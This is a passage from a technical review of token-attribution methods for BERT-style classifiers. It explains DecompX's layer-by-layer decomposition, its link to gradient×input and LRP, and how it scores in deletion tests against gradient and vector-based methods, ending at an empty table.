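This limitation may matter less for reviews than for other tasks. Fine-tuning on sentiment encourages BERT to collect information from sentiment words in the CLS vector, and in most reviews these words mainly support the predicted class. In MNLI, one phrase can be evidence that two sentences contradict each other while the rest is evidence that one follows from the other. ALTI would highlight both, and a deletion test would penalize it for giving a high rank to the phrase that counts against the prediction. ALTI-Logit, a later version for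 models that generate text, addresses the problem by scoring how much each token contributes to the logit of a particular next word.

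## How DecompX follows each token through the model

GlobEnc and ALTI use rollout to combine layers, leave out the feed-forward networks and stop before the classification head. DecompX (Modarressi et al., 2023) removes all three limits by carrying each token's part of every vector through every component of the model, up to the logits.

### What rollout loses

Because rollout keeps only one number per part, it can't account for how the next layer's effect on a part depends on the part's direction. Suppose the vector at one position is the sum of (3, 0) from "superb" and (0, 1) from "plot". By length, the two words have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. If the next layer takes nothing from other positions, multiplies the first component by 0.1 and multiplies the second by 2, the parts become (0.3, 0) and (0, 2), and the shares change to 0.13 and 0.87. Rollout would still give 0.75 and 0.25, because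 the only information it uses from the next layer is that the position drew only on itself.

Rollout also misses cancellation. A token's content can reach the CLS vector by two routes, for example as (2, 0) through one position and (−2, 0) through another. These vectors add up to zero, so the token contributes nothing, but rollout adds a positive number for each route and gives the token a positive score.

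Keeping the vectors avoids both errors but takes much more memory. For a text of 128 tokens, each layer of BERT-base outputs 128 vectors of 768 numbers, or about 98,000 numbers. DecompX splits each vector into 128 vectors of the same size, one for each input token, which raises the total to 12.6 million numbers.

### Attention, residual connections and normalization

From the first layer on, DecompX writes the vector at every position $i$ as a sum, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$, in which each term comes from one input token $k$. In GlobEnc's single-layer formula, each term comes from a position, whose vector may already mix several tokens.

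In the attention mechanism, position $i$ collects token $k$'s part from every position $j$. Leaving biases aside for the moment, the result is

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\, W^h x_{j \leftarrow k},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W^h$ combines the matrices that a head applies to the vectors it collects. DecompX takes the attention weights $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ from the model's ordinary run on the text and treats them as constants. For example, suppose there is one head, $W$ changes nothing, and position 1 puts a weight of 0.8 on itself and 0.2 on position 2. If the part from "superb" is (1, 0) at position 1 and (4, 1) at position 2, its new part at position 1 is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (4, 1) = (1.6, 0.2).

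The residual connection adds the old part to the new one, $z^+_{i \leftarrow k} = z_{i \leftarrow k} + x_{i \leftarrow k}$. DecompX then splits layer normalization as GlobEnc and ALTI do, treating the complete vector's standard deviation as another constant, but every token influences it. A token that doubles the standard deviation halves the other tokens' parts, and its score doesn't reflect this.

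### Sharing out the biases

A Transformer also adds constant vectors, or biases, in its attention mechanism, normalization steps, feed-forward networks and classification head. No token supplies them, so a method must either report them separately or divide them among the tokens. DecompX divides them using a rule named AbsDot. Token $k$ gets the fraction

$$\omega_k = \frac{|\,b \cdot z_{i \leftarrow k}|}{\sum_m |\,b \cdot z_{i \leftarrow m}|}$$

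of each bias $b$, where the dot is the ordinary dot product. A token gets a larger share if its part is long and lies along the same line as the bias, whether it points the same way or the opposite way.

For example, if the bias is (2, 0) and the parts are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), the dot products are 6 and −2, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The parts become (4.5, 1) and (−0.5, 2), which add up to the correct new vector, (4, 3). Without the absolute values, the shares would be 1.5 and −0.5, and dot products that nearly cancel, such as 6 and −5.9, would give shares of 60 and −59.

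Because AbsDot uses absolute values, a word's score can depend on whether we add up its pieces before or after the calculation. Suppose three tokens have dot products of 6, −2 and 4, and the first two are pieces of one word. If we calculate each piece's share and then add them, the word's share is 0.67. If we add the pieces' dot products first, the word has a dot product of 4 and a share of 0.5.

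Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, faced the same choice in a closely related method. They proved that, with their way of returning biases to the tokens, phrase scores equal the sum of word scores only if the shares are signed. In deletion tests, their method scored best when it used signed shares and switched to absolute ones where the signed shares became unstable. Scores fell further the more often they used absolute shares beyond that. This suggests that AbsDot is workable but not obviously the best choice.

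### The activation step

In a feed-forward network, only the non-linear activation function between the two matrices causes difficulty. If $u$ is the input to one unit and $u_k$ is token $k$'s part of it, DecompX multiplies each part by the ratio of the unit's output to its input:

$$g(u) = \sum_k \frac{g(u)}{u}\, u_k.$$

BERT uses the activation function GELU, a smooth version of ReLU, $\max(0, u)$. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −1 to a GELU unit, so its input is 2 and its output is 1.954. DecompX multiplies each contribution by the ratio of output to input, 0.977, which gives 2.93 and −0.98. These sum to the output. A gradient-based method would instead use the slope of GELU at 2, which is 1.085. The table also includes Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates.

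| Rule | Token contributing 3 | Token contributing −1 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecompX's ratio | 2.93 | −0.98 | 1.95 |
| Slope at the input | 3.26 | −1.09 | 2.17 |
| Shapley values | 2.55 | −0.60 | 1.95 |

The slope can also reverse signs. If two tokens contribute 1 and −3, the input is −2, where GELU's slope is −0.085. Multiplying the contributions by the slope gives scores of −0.09 and 0.26, so the token that lowered the input gets the positive score. GELU's ratio of output to input is always between 0 and 1, so multiplying by it preserves each contribution's sign.

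With ReLU, contributions of 1 and −3 from two tokens produce an output of zero, and DecompX's ratio assigns zero to both. But without the second token, which suppresses the first, the output would have been 1. Shapley values would assign the tokens 0.5 and −0.5, which also sum to zero. The ratio is one defensible rule among several, but it does not account for this kind of suppression.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that if an activation function is zero at zero, the ratio $g(u)/u$ is its average slope between 0 and $u$. If the function isn't zero at zero, tiny inputs can get very large scores. A sigmoid, for example, returns about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so its ratio there is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP, which uses the same ratio, failed to produce meaningful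 attributions with such functions. GELU, ReLU and the tanh function in BERT's classification head avoid this problem because they all pass through zero.

An average slope from zero is also what integrated gradients computes with a baseline of zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients for exactly this step. They describe their split as exact and DecompX's as a "coarse linear approximation", but the integral gives the same ratio:

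$$u_k \int_0^1 g'(t u)\, dt = u_k\, \frac{g(u) - g(0)}{u} = u_k\, \frac{g(u)}{u}.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues' method also differs from DecompX in that it keeps the bias as a separate term, analyses one layer at a time and reduces the resulting vectors to their lengths. They compared integrated gradients with Shapley values on a very small BERT and got similar layer-level results, so the choice of rule may matter less in practice than for a single ReLU unit.

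Their measurements suggest how much GlobEnc and ALTI miss by ignoring feed-forward networks. For each layer, they computed 1 minus the rank correlation between the token-to-token scores before and after the feed-forward network. This change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. For example, in "Tokyo is the capital of ___", the network in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the blank.

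Later steps undo much of the feed-forward network's effect. The residual connection usually carries a vector more than twice as long as the network's output, and the next normalization tends to shrink the dimensions that the network enlarges most. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalization scales, the average change fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2. Leaving out feed-forward networks may therefore do less harm than their size suggests, at least to maps based on vector length. Those maps don't show how the networks affect a particular class.

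### Signed scores for each class

After the last layer, DecompX passes the parts of the CLS vector through the classification head. In BERT the head multiplies by a matrix, applies tanh, and multiplies by a second matrix that produces one number per class. DecompX handles tanh with the same ratio rule as GELU. The result is a single number $y_{c \leftarrow k}$ for each token $k$ and class $c$, and these numbers sum to the logit:

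$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}.$$

The film review from the introduction might have these made-up scores:

| Token | Positive class | Negative class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| superb | 2.4 | −1.9 |
| thin | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| All others | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Logit | 2.0 | −1.5 |

Unlike GlobEnc and ALTI, DecompX identifies "thin" as evidence against "positive" and for "negative". This is an advantage in deletion tests, but it comes from using signed scores and including the classification head, which signed gradient×input also does.

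The scores sum to the logit, but this is limited evidence of faithfulness, because dividing the logit equally among all the tokens would give the same sum. The sum guarantees that the method accounts for the whole logit, but each token's share still depends on the rules for activation functions and biases and on the decision to treat attention weights as constants.

### The link to gradient×input

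These constants also connect DecompX to the gradient-based family. Run the model on a text, record every attention weight, every standard deviation and every activation ratio, and then build a second network in which these numbers can't change. For this text, the second network produces the same output as the first. But all it does now is multiply vectors by fixed matrices and add them, so each logit is linear in the input embeddings apart from the biases:

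$$y_c = \sum_k J_{c,k}\, e_k + B_c.$$

Here $e_k$ is token $k$'s embedding, $J_{c,k}$ is a row vector that combines every route from token $k$ to class $c$, and $B_c$ is the total effect of the biases. Token $k$'s part of the logit $y_c$ is $J_{c,k}\, e_k$, which DecompX would compute by carrying vectors forward without biases. In the fixed network, $J_{c,k}$ is also the derivative of $y_c$ with respect to $e_k$. Without biases, DecompX therefore equals gradient×input on the fixed network, with the components added up with their signs.

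Suppose the GELU unit from above has the input $3a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are one-number embeddings that both equal 1, and the logit is twice the unit's output, or 3.91. With the ratio of output to input fixed at 0.977, the derivatives are 5.86 for $a$ and −1.95 for $b$. Multiplying them by the embeddings gives scores of 5.86 and −1.95, which are twice DecompX's 2.93 and −0.98 and sum to the logit. The ordinary derivatives are 6.51 and −2.17, which sum to 4.34 rather than 3.91.

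Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved the corresponding result for LRP. For each of the rules for linear layers, activation functions, attention and normalization, they showed that gradient×input gives the LRP scores if the software treats the right quantity as a constant when computing the derivative. Their proofs don't mention DecompX, but the standard version of LRP for Transformers fixes the same three quantities. It differs from DecompX in its treatment of biases, which absorb part of the logit in LRP. AttnLRP, a later variant, lets the attention weights vary.

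| Method | Attention weights | Standard deviations | Slope of activation functions | Biases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | Vary | Vary | At the input | Get no score |
| DecompX | Fixed | Fixed | Average from zero | Divided among tokens |
| LRP | Fixed | Fixed | Average from zero | Absorb a share |
| AttnLRP | Vary | Fixed | Average from zero | Absorb a share |

The two families therefore differ mainly in what they hold fixed. Carrying vectors forward or derivatives backward affects memory and speed, since one backward pass gives all the token scores for a class, but it need not change the scores. With ReLU the families differ even less, because the function's average slope between zero and the input equals its slope at the input. DecompX then differs from ordinary gradient×input only in how it treats attention, normalization and biases.

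The calculation also works on recent language models. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, fixed the attention weights, normalization and activation gates of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 for the text "The bridge out of Marin is the". Multiplying the resulting derivatives by the embeddings reproduced each model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million at standard precision, but using the ordinary derivatives did not. Many such models have no biases in their linear layers, so dividing biases among the tokens is rarely an issue.

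In these models, however, the feed-forward networks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. In Llama 3, Golden fixed one factor, so all the credit went to the other. If the factors are 3 and 2, the output is 6 whichever one is fixed, but the credit is traced back to the tokens through a different factor. An almost perfect reconstruction therefore shows that the arithmetic is correct, but not whether the credit is assigned correctly. Golden also notes that the fixed network matches the model only for the exact text used to build it, so it no longer matches once a deletion test masks a word.

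### What fixed attention leaves out

A token can influence a prediction by changing where the model attends, even if it supplies little of the content that the model collects. Suppose that "not" changes the vector at "bad" in the first layer of a sentiment classifier, and as a result CLS gives "bad" an attention weight of 0.1 in the second layer instead of 0.6. If a weight of 1 on "bad" would add −5 to the positive logit, "bad" now adds −0.5 instead of −3, so "not" has raised the logit by 2.5 through the attention weight alone. DecompX gives "bad" a score of −0.5 and gives "not" nothing for this effect, although "not" still gets a score for any of its own content that reaches CLS.

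Ordinary gradients include a token's effect on the attention weights, but they can badly underestimate it. Each weight $\alpha$ comes from a softmax function, so it changes at a rate of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ as its underlying score changes. This rate is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. Deleting a token with a weight of 0.99 would redirect nearly all the attention, yet the gradient through that weight is close to zero.

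Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much fixing attention matters. Their method, like DecompX, fixes the attention weights and standard deviations. It requires ReLU, so they replaced GELU in RoBERTa and fine-tuned the model again. They then compared the size of the gradient that reaches the input through attention weights and standard deviations with that of the gradient through the vectors themselves. The values were 0.0006 and 10.35 on SST-2, and 0.0001 and 1.55 on IMDB. In an English-to-German translation model they were 2.26 and 15.05, so the gradient through attention weights and standard deviations, which the method ignores, was much more important there.

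The sentiment figures probably understate the risk of the omission. To isolate the attention weights and standard deviations, Yang and colleagues blocked the gradient through the vectors in the attention and normalization steps. That seems to exclude mixed routes, such as the one in the "not bad" example, where a word's content moves in one layer and changes an attention weight in the next.

Their deletion tests are more informative because they include integrated gradients run both normally and with the attention weights and standard deviations fixed. The table shows the average drop in the predicted output's probability, in percentage points, after deleting the top 20% of tokens in a review or four tokens in a translation.

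| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 43.60 | 30.56 | 68.23 |
| Integrated gradients, attention and normalization fixed | 45.58 | 46.08 | 67.92 |
| Yang and colleagues, biases separate | 48.94 | 81.63 | 66.98 |
| Yang and colleagues, biases partly returned to tokens | 57.69 | 87.11 | 67.95 |

Holding attention and normalization fixed improved integrated gradients on both sentiment datasets, by 2 points on SST-2 and 15.5 on IMDB, but made almost no difference in translation. So a method can ignore a real influence and still rank words better, perhaps because the extra gradient is mostly noise. On SST-2, the treatment of biases had a larger effect, adding 8.75 points to the score of Yang and colleagues' own method. The decomposition loses its advantage in translation, where all four scores are within 1.3 points of one another.

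In a sentiment example from the DecompX paper, the model wrongly classified "if steven soderbergh's 'solaris' is a failure it is a glorious failure" as negative. The prediction changed only when both occurrences of "failure" were masked. DecompX highlighted both, while integrated gradients and leave-one-out scores missed the first.

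## DecompX against gradient methods on four datasets

Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base models that they had fine-tuned for four tasks: sentiment (SST-2), the relation between two sentences (MNLI), whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain).

For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token and measured AOPC and accuracy. The table gives the AOPC scores, where higher is better.

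| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| Gradient×input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |

DecompX came first on every dataset. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.072 on QNLI to 0.211 on SST-2. An appendix to the paper repeats the experiment with RoBERTa-base, and DecompX did best there too.

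The other two vector-based methods, ALTI and GlobEnc, did not consistently beat the gradient methods. ALTI beat both gradient methods on SST-2 and HateXplain, where the input is a single text, but lost to both on MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of texts. GlobEnc lost to both on all four datasets. Ferrando and colleagues had reported that ALTI beat integrated gradients, but they had not tested it on sentence-pair tasks like MNLI and QNLI.

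ALTI's poor results on sentence pairs may be due to its lack of class-specific scores, which probably matters more for these tasks than for reviews. The gradient methods differentiate the predicted class's output, so even their unsigned scores relate to that class.

### Keeping only a few tokens

Modarressi and colleagues also tried keeping only the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest on SST-2, which is about two tokens in a typical sentence. BERT's accuracy on the full sentences was 92.89%. With the tokens chosen by DecompX, accuracy fell 2.64 points, to 90.25%. It fell 7.34 points with the best of the other vector-based methods and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

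When tokens were masked starting with those DecompX ranked least important, the average drop in probability on SST-2 was −0.001. The classifier was therefore about as confident without those tokens as with them.

DecompX also did best when a new BERT was trained on the selected tokens alone. But this test can reward a method for passing on the original model's prediction. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "thin", and the original model predicts "positive". A signed method picks "superb" and leaves out "thin", so the new model gets only the evidence for that prediction. An unsigned method may pick both words, which gives the new model evidence for both labels. The new model may then do worse, even if the unsigned method correctly identified the two words that mattered.

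### What the classification head contributes

Modarressi and colleagues removed parts of DecompX one at a time to find out which ones matter. Without the classification head, DecompX stops at the final CLS vector and scores each token by the norm of its contribution to that vector. The next table compares the resulting drop in AOPC with the full method's lead over integrated gradients.

| | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
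| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| DecompX without the classification head | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| Loss from removing the head | 0.339 | 0.112 | 0.073 | 0.177 |
| Full method's lead over integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.167 |

Without the classification head, DecompX loses its lead on three of the four datasets. It falls slightly behind integrated gradients on QNLI and HateXplain, and on SST-2 it does worse than every other method in the first table, including GlobEnc. On MNLI it is still slightly ahead of integrated gradients.

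So most of DecompX's advantage over integrated gradients depends on its last step, which converts vectors into signed scores for a class. Tracking vectors through 12 layers does not produce that advantage on its own.

Without the head, however, DecompX's scores no longer refer to a class and no longer have signs. The gradient scores in this comparison also had no signs, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the gradient vectors to L2 norms, but those scores still referred to the predicted class. DecompX without the head was therefore at a disadvantage, and its near-ties on three datasets are a respectable result.

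### Why deletion tests reward signs

The sign alone can matter a lot. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up a contribution from each word: 3 for "superb", −2 for "thin", and 0 for "plot" and "acting". The total is 1, which gives the positive class a probability of 0.73. Masking a word removes its contribution.

One method gives these contributions exactly. Another gives only their absolute values, so it ranks "thin" second instead of last. The table shows the probability of the positive class as we mask the words in each ranking, starting from the top.

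| Words masked | Signed: superb, plot, acting, thin | Unsigned: superb, thin, plot, acting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean drop over the four steps | 0.52 | 0.33 |

After one step, both rankings have removed "superb" and left "thin", so the classifier predicts "negative". The unsigned ranking removes "thin" next, which brings the probability back up to 0.50. The signed ranking keeps "thin" until the end, so it scores a large drop at two more steps. Accuracy would also favour the signed ranking, because the prediction stays wrong for longer.

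The sign also helps when the lowest-ranked words are removed first, a test where a lower mean drop is better. The signed ranking starts with "thin", whose removal raises the positive probability to 0.95, and its mean drop is −0.11. The unsigned ranking starts with the two neutral words, and its mean drop is about zero.

DecompX's score on SST-2 suggests that it benefited in this way. An average drop of 0.627 means that the predicted class's probability after masking averaged at most 0.373. If the classifier gave the same probabilities for every fully masked sentence, that average would be about 0.5, because SST-2 has about equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. To fall below that, masking by DecompX's ranking must often have left words that pointed to the opposite class. For integrated gradients, the average could have been as high as 0.66.

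Modarressi and colleagues present DecompX's signed scores as a strength. That is fair, because users of a heat map usually want to know which words counted against the prediction. It is a weaker argument for vector-based methods in general, since gradient methods can keep their signs too.

### How the comparison handled integrated gradients

Integrated gradients may have been handicapped by the large step size as well as by the L2 norm. Modarressi and colleagues used a step size of 0.1, which means they computed about 10 gradients along the line from the baseline to the real input. Ferrando and colleagues had used 100 steps.

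With too few steps, the method can miss a real effect. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 between 2% and 8% of the way along the line and is flat everywhere else. With 10 steps, the gradients taken at 10%, 20% and so on are all zero, so the input gets a score of zero. With 100 steps, several gradients fall in the steep part and the score is close to 1. Researchers can detect this problem by checking whether the signed scores satisfy completeness.

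The number of steps probably isn't the main explanation for the results, though. On SST-2, integrated gradients trailed ALTI by 0.094 in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, which used 100 steps, and by 0.076 in Modarressi and colleagues' experiment, which used fewer. The two papers calculated their scores differently, so this is only weak evidence that extra steps don't close the gap.

A fairer comparison would sum the signed components of integrated gradients, use enough steps for the total to be accurate, and run the same deletion test on the same BERT models. Ranking tokens by the absolute values of DecompX's scores would also help, because it would keep the classification head but remove the signs, separating the two effects that the ablation combines.

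### Experiments with signed gradients

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) comes closest to providing this missing control. It compares signed and unsigned versions of the same methods on 16 datasets, including SST-2, MNLI and QNLI, but does not test DecompX.

They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-base so that its training would include masked text. In each batch, they left half the texts intact and masked a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. This did not reduce the model's accuracy on unmasked text. They then masked the highest-ranked tokens in stages, recalculating the scores after each stage, and compared the model's accuracy with its accuracy under random masking.

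For each method, the table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was than under random masking, averaged over the masking levels. Higher numbers are better, and a negative number means the method did worse than random masking.

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 18.5 | 24.4 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
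| Gradient×input, signed | −3.7 | 0.6 | −3.7 |
| Gradient×input, unsigned | 7.1 | 5.7 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 34.7 | 46.1 |
| Leave-one-out, unsigned | 16.6 | 11.8 | 14.0 |

Keeping the signs at least doubled the score of integrated gradients on all three datasets. It also improved the score on 12 of the other 13 datasets. The exception was CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the two versions had similar scores (8.1 and 8.7). On SST-2, signed integrated gradients pushed the model's average accuracy below its accuracy on fully masked text. Madsen and colleagues explain that signed methods can make the model predict the opposite label. They therefore expected signed methods to do better, and they leave readers to decide whether it is fair to compare signed methods with unsigned ones.

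Signed scores gained 18.1 points over unsigned ones on SST-2, 9.4 on MNLI and 13.0 on QNLI. If integrated gradients had gained as much in Modarressi and colleagues' experiment, its AOPC would have been about 0.52, 0.67 and 0.51. It would then have beaten DecompX on QNLI, come close on MNLI and stayed well behind on SST-2. This estimate is rough because the models differ and one experiment measured accuracy while the other measured probability. The unsigned scores also differ, since Madsen and colleagues used the absolute value of what amounts to the signed sum rather than the L2 norm.

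### Signs help only when they are right

Gradient×input shows the opposite pattern. Its signed version did worse than its unsigned version on all 16 datasets, and worse than random masking on SST-2 and QNLI. Using the L2 norm therefore probably didn't hurt gradient×input in the DecompX comparison, and may have helped it. Zafar and colleagues' results suggest the same.

The evidence on integrated gradients is less consistent. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the L2 norm with the mean of the components on natural language inference, the task in MNLI. The mean is the signed sum divided by a constant, so it ranks tokens in the same order. The L2 norm had better comprehensiveness in most cases, including for integrated gradients, but the results for sufficiency were mixed. It is therefore premature to assume that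 signed integrated gradients would match DecompX.

These results strengthen one part of the case for DecompX. Biases aside, DecompX is signed gradient×input with the attention weights, standard deviations and activation ratios held fixed. Ordinary signed gradient×input often gets the signs wrong, judging by its results in Madsen and colleagues' test, but DecompX's signs were good enough to reverse many of BERT's predictions on SST-2. Fixing those quantities seems to make the signs much more reliable, so DecompX's advantage over gradient×input is probably real. Its advantage over integrated gradients is harder to judge.

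Signed leave-one-out, a simple method that masks each word in turn, beat signed integrated gradients by a wide margin on all three datasets in Madsen and colleagues' experiment. The experiment favored leave-one-out somewhat, because they had trained the model to handle masked text and the method closely resembles the test. But Modarressi and colleagues left perturbation methods out of their comparison, so DecompX's first place among gradient-based and vector-based methods doesn't show that it would beat leave-one-out.

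### The case for propagating vectors

Modarressi and colleagues credit two other features of DecompX. It carries vectors through the layers instead of using rollout, and it includes the feed-forward networks.

The fairest way to assess the effect of propagating the vectors and including the feed-forward networks is to compare GlobEnc with DecompX without its classification head, because both then score tokens by vector length, which has no sign. This version of DecompX leads by 0.093 on MNLI, 0.038 on QNLI and 0.034 on HateXplain, but trails by 0.019 on SST-2. The two features therefore seem to help on most tasks, but much less than the classification head does.

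To separate the two features, Modarressi and colleagues added the feed-forward networks to GlobEnc while keeping rollout. This improved GlobEnc and brought it closer to the gradient methods. Removing the networks from DecompX lowered its AOPC. The networks may matter more for DecompX than Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements of vector lengths suggest, because the classification head can be sensitive to even a small change in a vector.

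Including biases had only a slight effect on DecompX's AOPC. Modarressi and colleagues included them mainly to make the heat maps easier to interpret. In an MNLI example, leaving them out didn't change the ranking of the tokens but shifted their scores, so the map no longer showed correctly which tokens supported the prediction and which opposed it. A deletion test can't detect this error because it uses only the ranking. Yang and colleagues had found a much larger effect on SST-2 when they returned biases to the tokens in their own method, so the slight effect in DecompX may not apply to other decompositions.

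Another study's results are more favourable to unsigned vector-based methods. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested DecompX with and without the classification head on SST-2, using BigBird-RoBERTa, a model designed for longer texts. They also tested ALTI, gradient×input, attention weights and attention rollout. ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

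This conflicts with Modarressi and colleagues' ablation, in which DecompX without the head did worse than gradient×input on SST-2 and far worse than ALTI. The two studies used different models and calculated the scores differently, which may explain the disagreement. Signed scores can't explain every win over gradient methods, since ALTI's scores are unsigned. Ferreira and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, the stronger of the two gradient baselines in the DecompX paper. Edin and colleagues later did, and DecompX still came first on longer Yelp reviews.

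## An independent comparison and a correction to the score

The teams that built ALTI and DecompX also ran the tests that first put those methods ahead of others. Edin and colleagues, who had no method of their own in the comparison, wrote *Normalized AOPC* to correct a flaw in the deletion test. They compared eight attribution methods to show how much the correction matters. Their first version, from 2024, covered six sentiment classifiers, and the 2025 revision added six more models and two more tasks.

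DecompX was the only vector-based method in the comparison. The others were attention weights from the last layer, three gradient-based methods (gradient×input, integrated gradients and DeepLift) and three perturbation methods (occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP's averages by fitting a linear model, as LIME does).

| Texts | Task | Number | Median words | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
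| Yelp | Sentiment | 1,000 | 52 | BERT and RoBERTa, each trained on Yelp, IMDB or SST-2 |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 1,000 | 132 | The same six |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | 400 | 19 | The same six |
| AG-News | Topic of a news article | 1,000 | 37 | BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 1,000 | 20 | BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 |

They also made two sets of texts with at most 12 words each, one of 339 Yelp reviews (median 5 words) and one of 66 SST-2 sentences (median 8 words).

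### Where DecompX wins and where it doesn't

Edin and colleagues call DecompX the best method on the longer Yelp reviews. The table gives the uncorrected comprehensiveness scores from their charts, which show four of the eight methods.

| Model | DecompX | LIME | Integrated gradients | Attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, trained on IMDB | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| BERT, trained on SST-2 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
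| BERT, trained on Yelp | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| RoBERTa, trained on IMDB | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SST-2 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| RoBERTa, trained on Yelp | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

DecompX led by at least 0.15 on every model. It had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency of the four methods for all six models on IMDB and on the longer SST-2 sentences. On AG-News, the charts include DecompX for two models, and it scored 0.58 on both. Integrated gradients scored at most 0.47 on any of the three models.

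SNLI is the exception, because DecompX did not clearly win there. On the one SNLI model with a DecompX score, integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.32, LIME 0.28 and DecompX 0.27. DecompX was slightly better on sufficiency, with 0.05 against 0.07 for LIME and 0.09 for integrated gradients. In the original DecompX paper, the method beat integrated gradients by a clear margin on MNLI, which is the same kind of task. One model is too little to overturn that result, but it is the only independent check of DecompX on sentence pairs here.

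The GPT-2 results on SNLI are hard to use. Integrated gradients had a comprehensiveness of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.56, so masking the words it ranked as important did no more damage than masking the ones it ranked as unimportant. Edin and colleagues suspect that the end-of-sequence token they used for masking disrupts the model wherever it appears in a sentence.

### Signs again

*Normalized AOPC* does not state how it reduced gradient vectors to single scores. In a paper on medical records from the same year, *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024), the same lead author used the L2 norm for both gradient×input and integrated gradients. If *Normalized AOPC* did the same, its integrated gradients scores were again unsigned.

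The comparison with LIME is more informative, because LIME's coefficients do have signs. DecompX beat it by 0.15 to 0.28 on the longer Yelp reviews, so signs alone probably don't explain DecompX's results.

LIME has a different problem with long texts. It learns from a sample of masked copies of the text, and the number of possible copies grows from 32 for a five-word review to about 4.5 quadrillion for a 52-word one. On the short Yelp reviews, LIME nearly matched DecompX on several models and beat it on the BERT trained on Yelp, 0.68 to 0.61.

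DecompX's lead over integrated gradients, which does not sample masked copies, was also smaller on short reviews. It was at least 0.21 on every model for the longer reviews and at most 0.11 for the short ones. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that a five-word review rarely contains evidence for both sides, so an unsigned score such as the L2 norm loses little information.

### Perfect explanations with different scores

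The flaw that Edin and colleagues set out to correct is that the best and worst possible AOPC depend on the model. They show this with small models whose workings are fully known. Each takes four features that are all equal to 1, and masking a feature sets it to 0. The first two models are linear:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both functions output 1, and each feature's true contribution is its weight. A perfect explanation of $f_1$ therefore ranks $x_4$ first, then $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_3$. Masking the features in that order lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. A perfect explanation of $f_2$ starts with the feature whose weight is 0.7, and its mean is 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because $f_2$ relies mostly on one feature.

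Two further models contain interactions. In the OR model a pair of features counts if either one is present, and in the AND model only if both are:

$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4), \qquad f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4).$$

The table gives the drops for the orders with the highest and lowest AOPC. The highest AOPC is the best possible comprehensiveness, and the lowest is the best possible sufficiency.

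| Model | Drops in the highest-scoring order | Highest AOPC | Drops in the lowest-scoring order | Lowest AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
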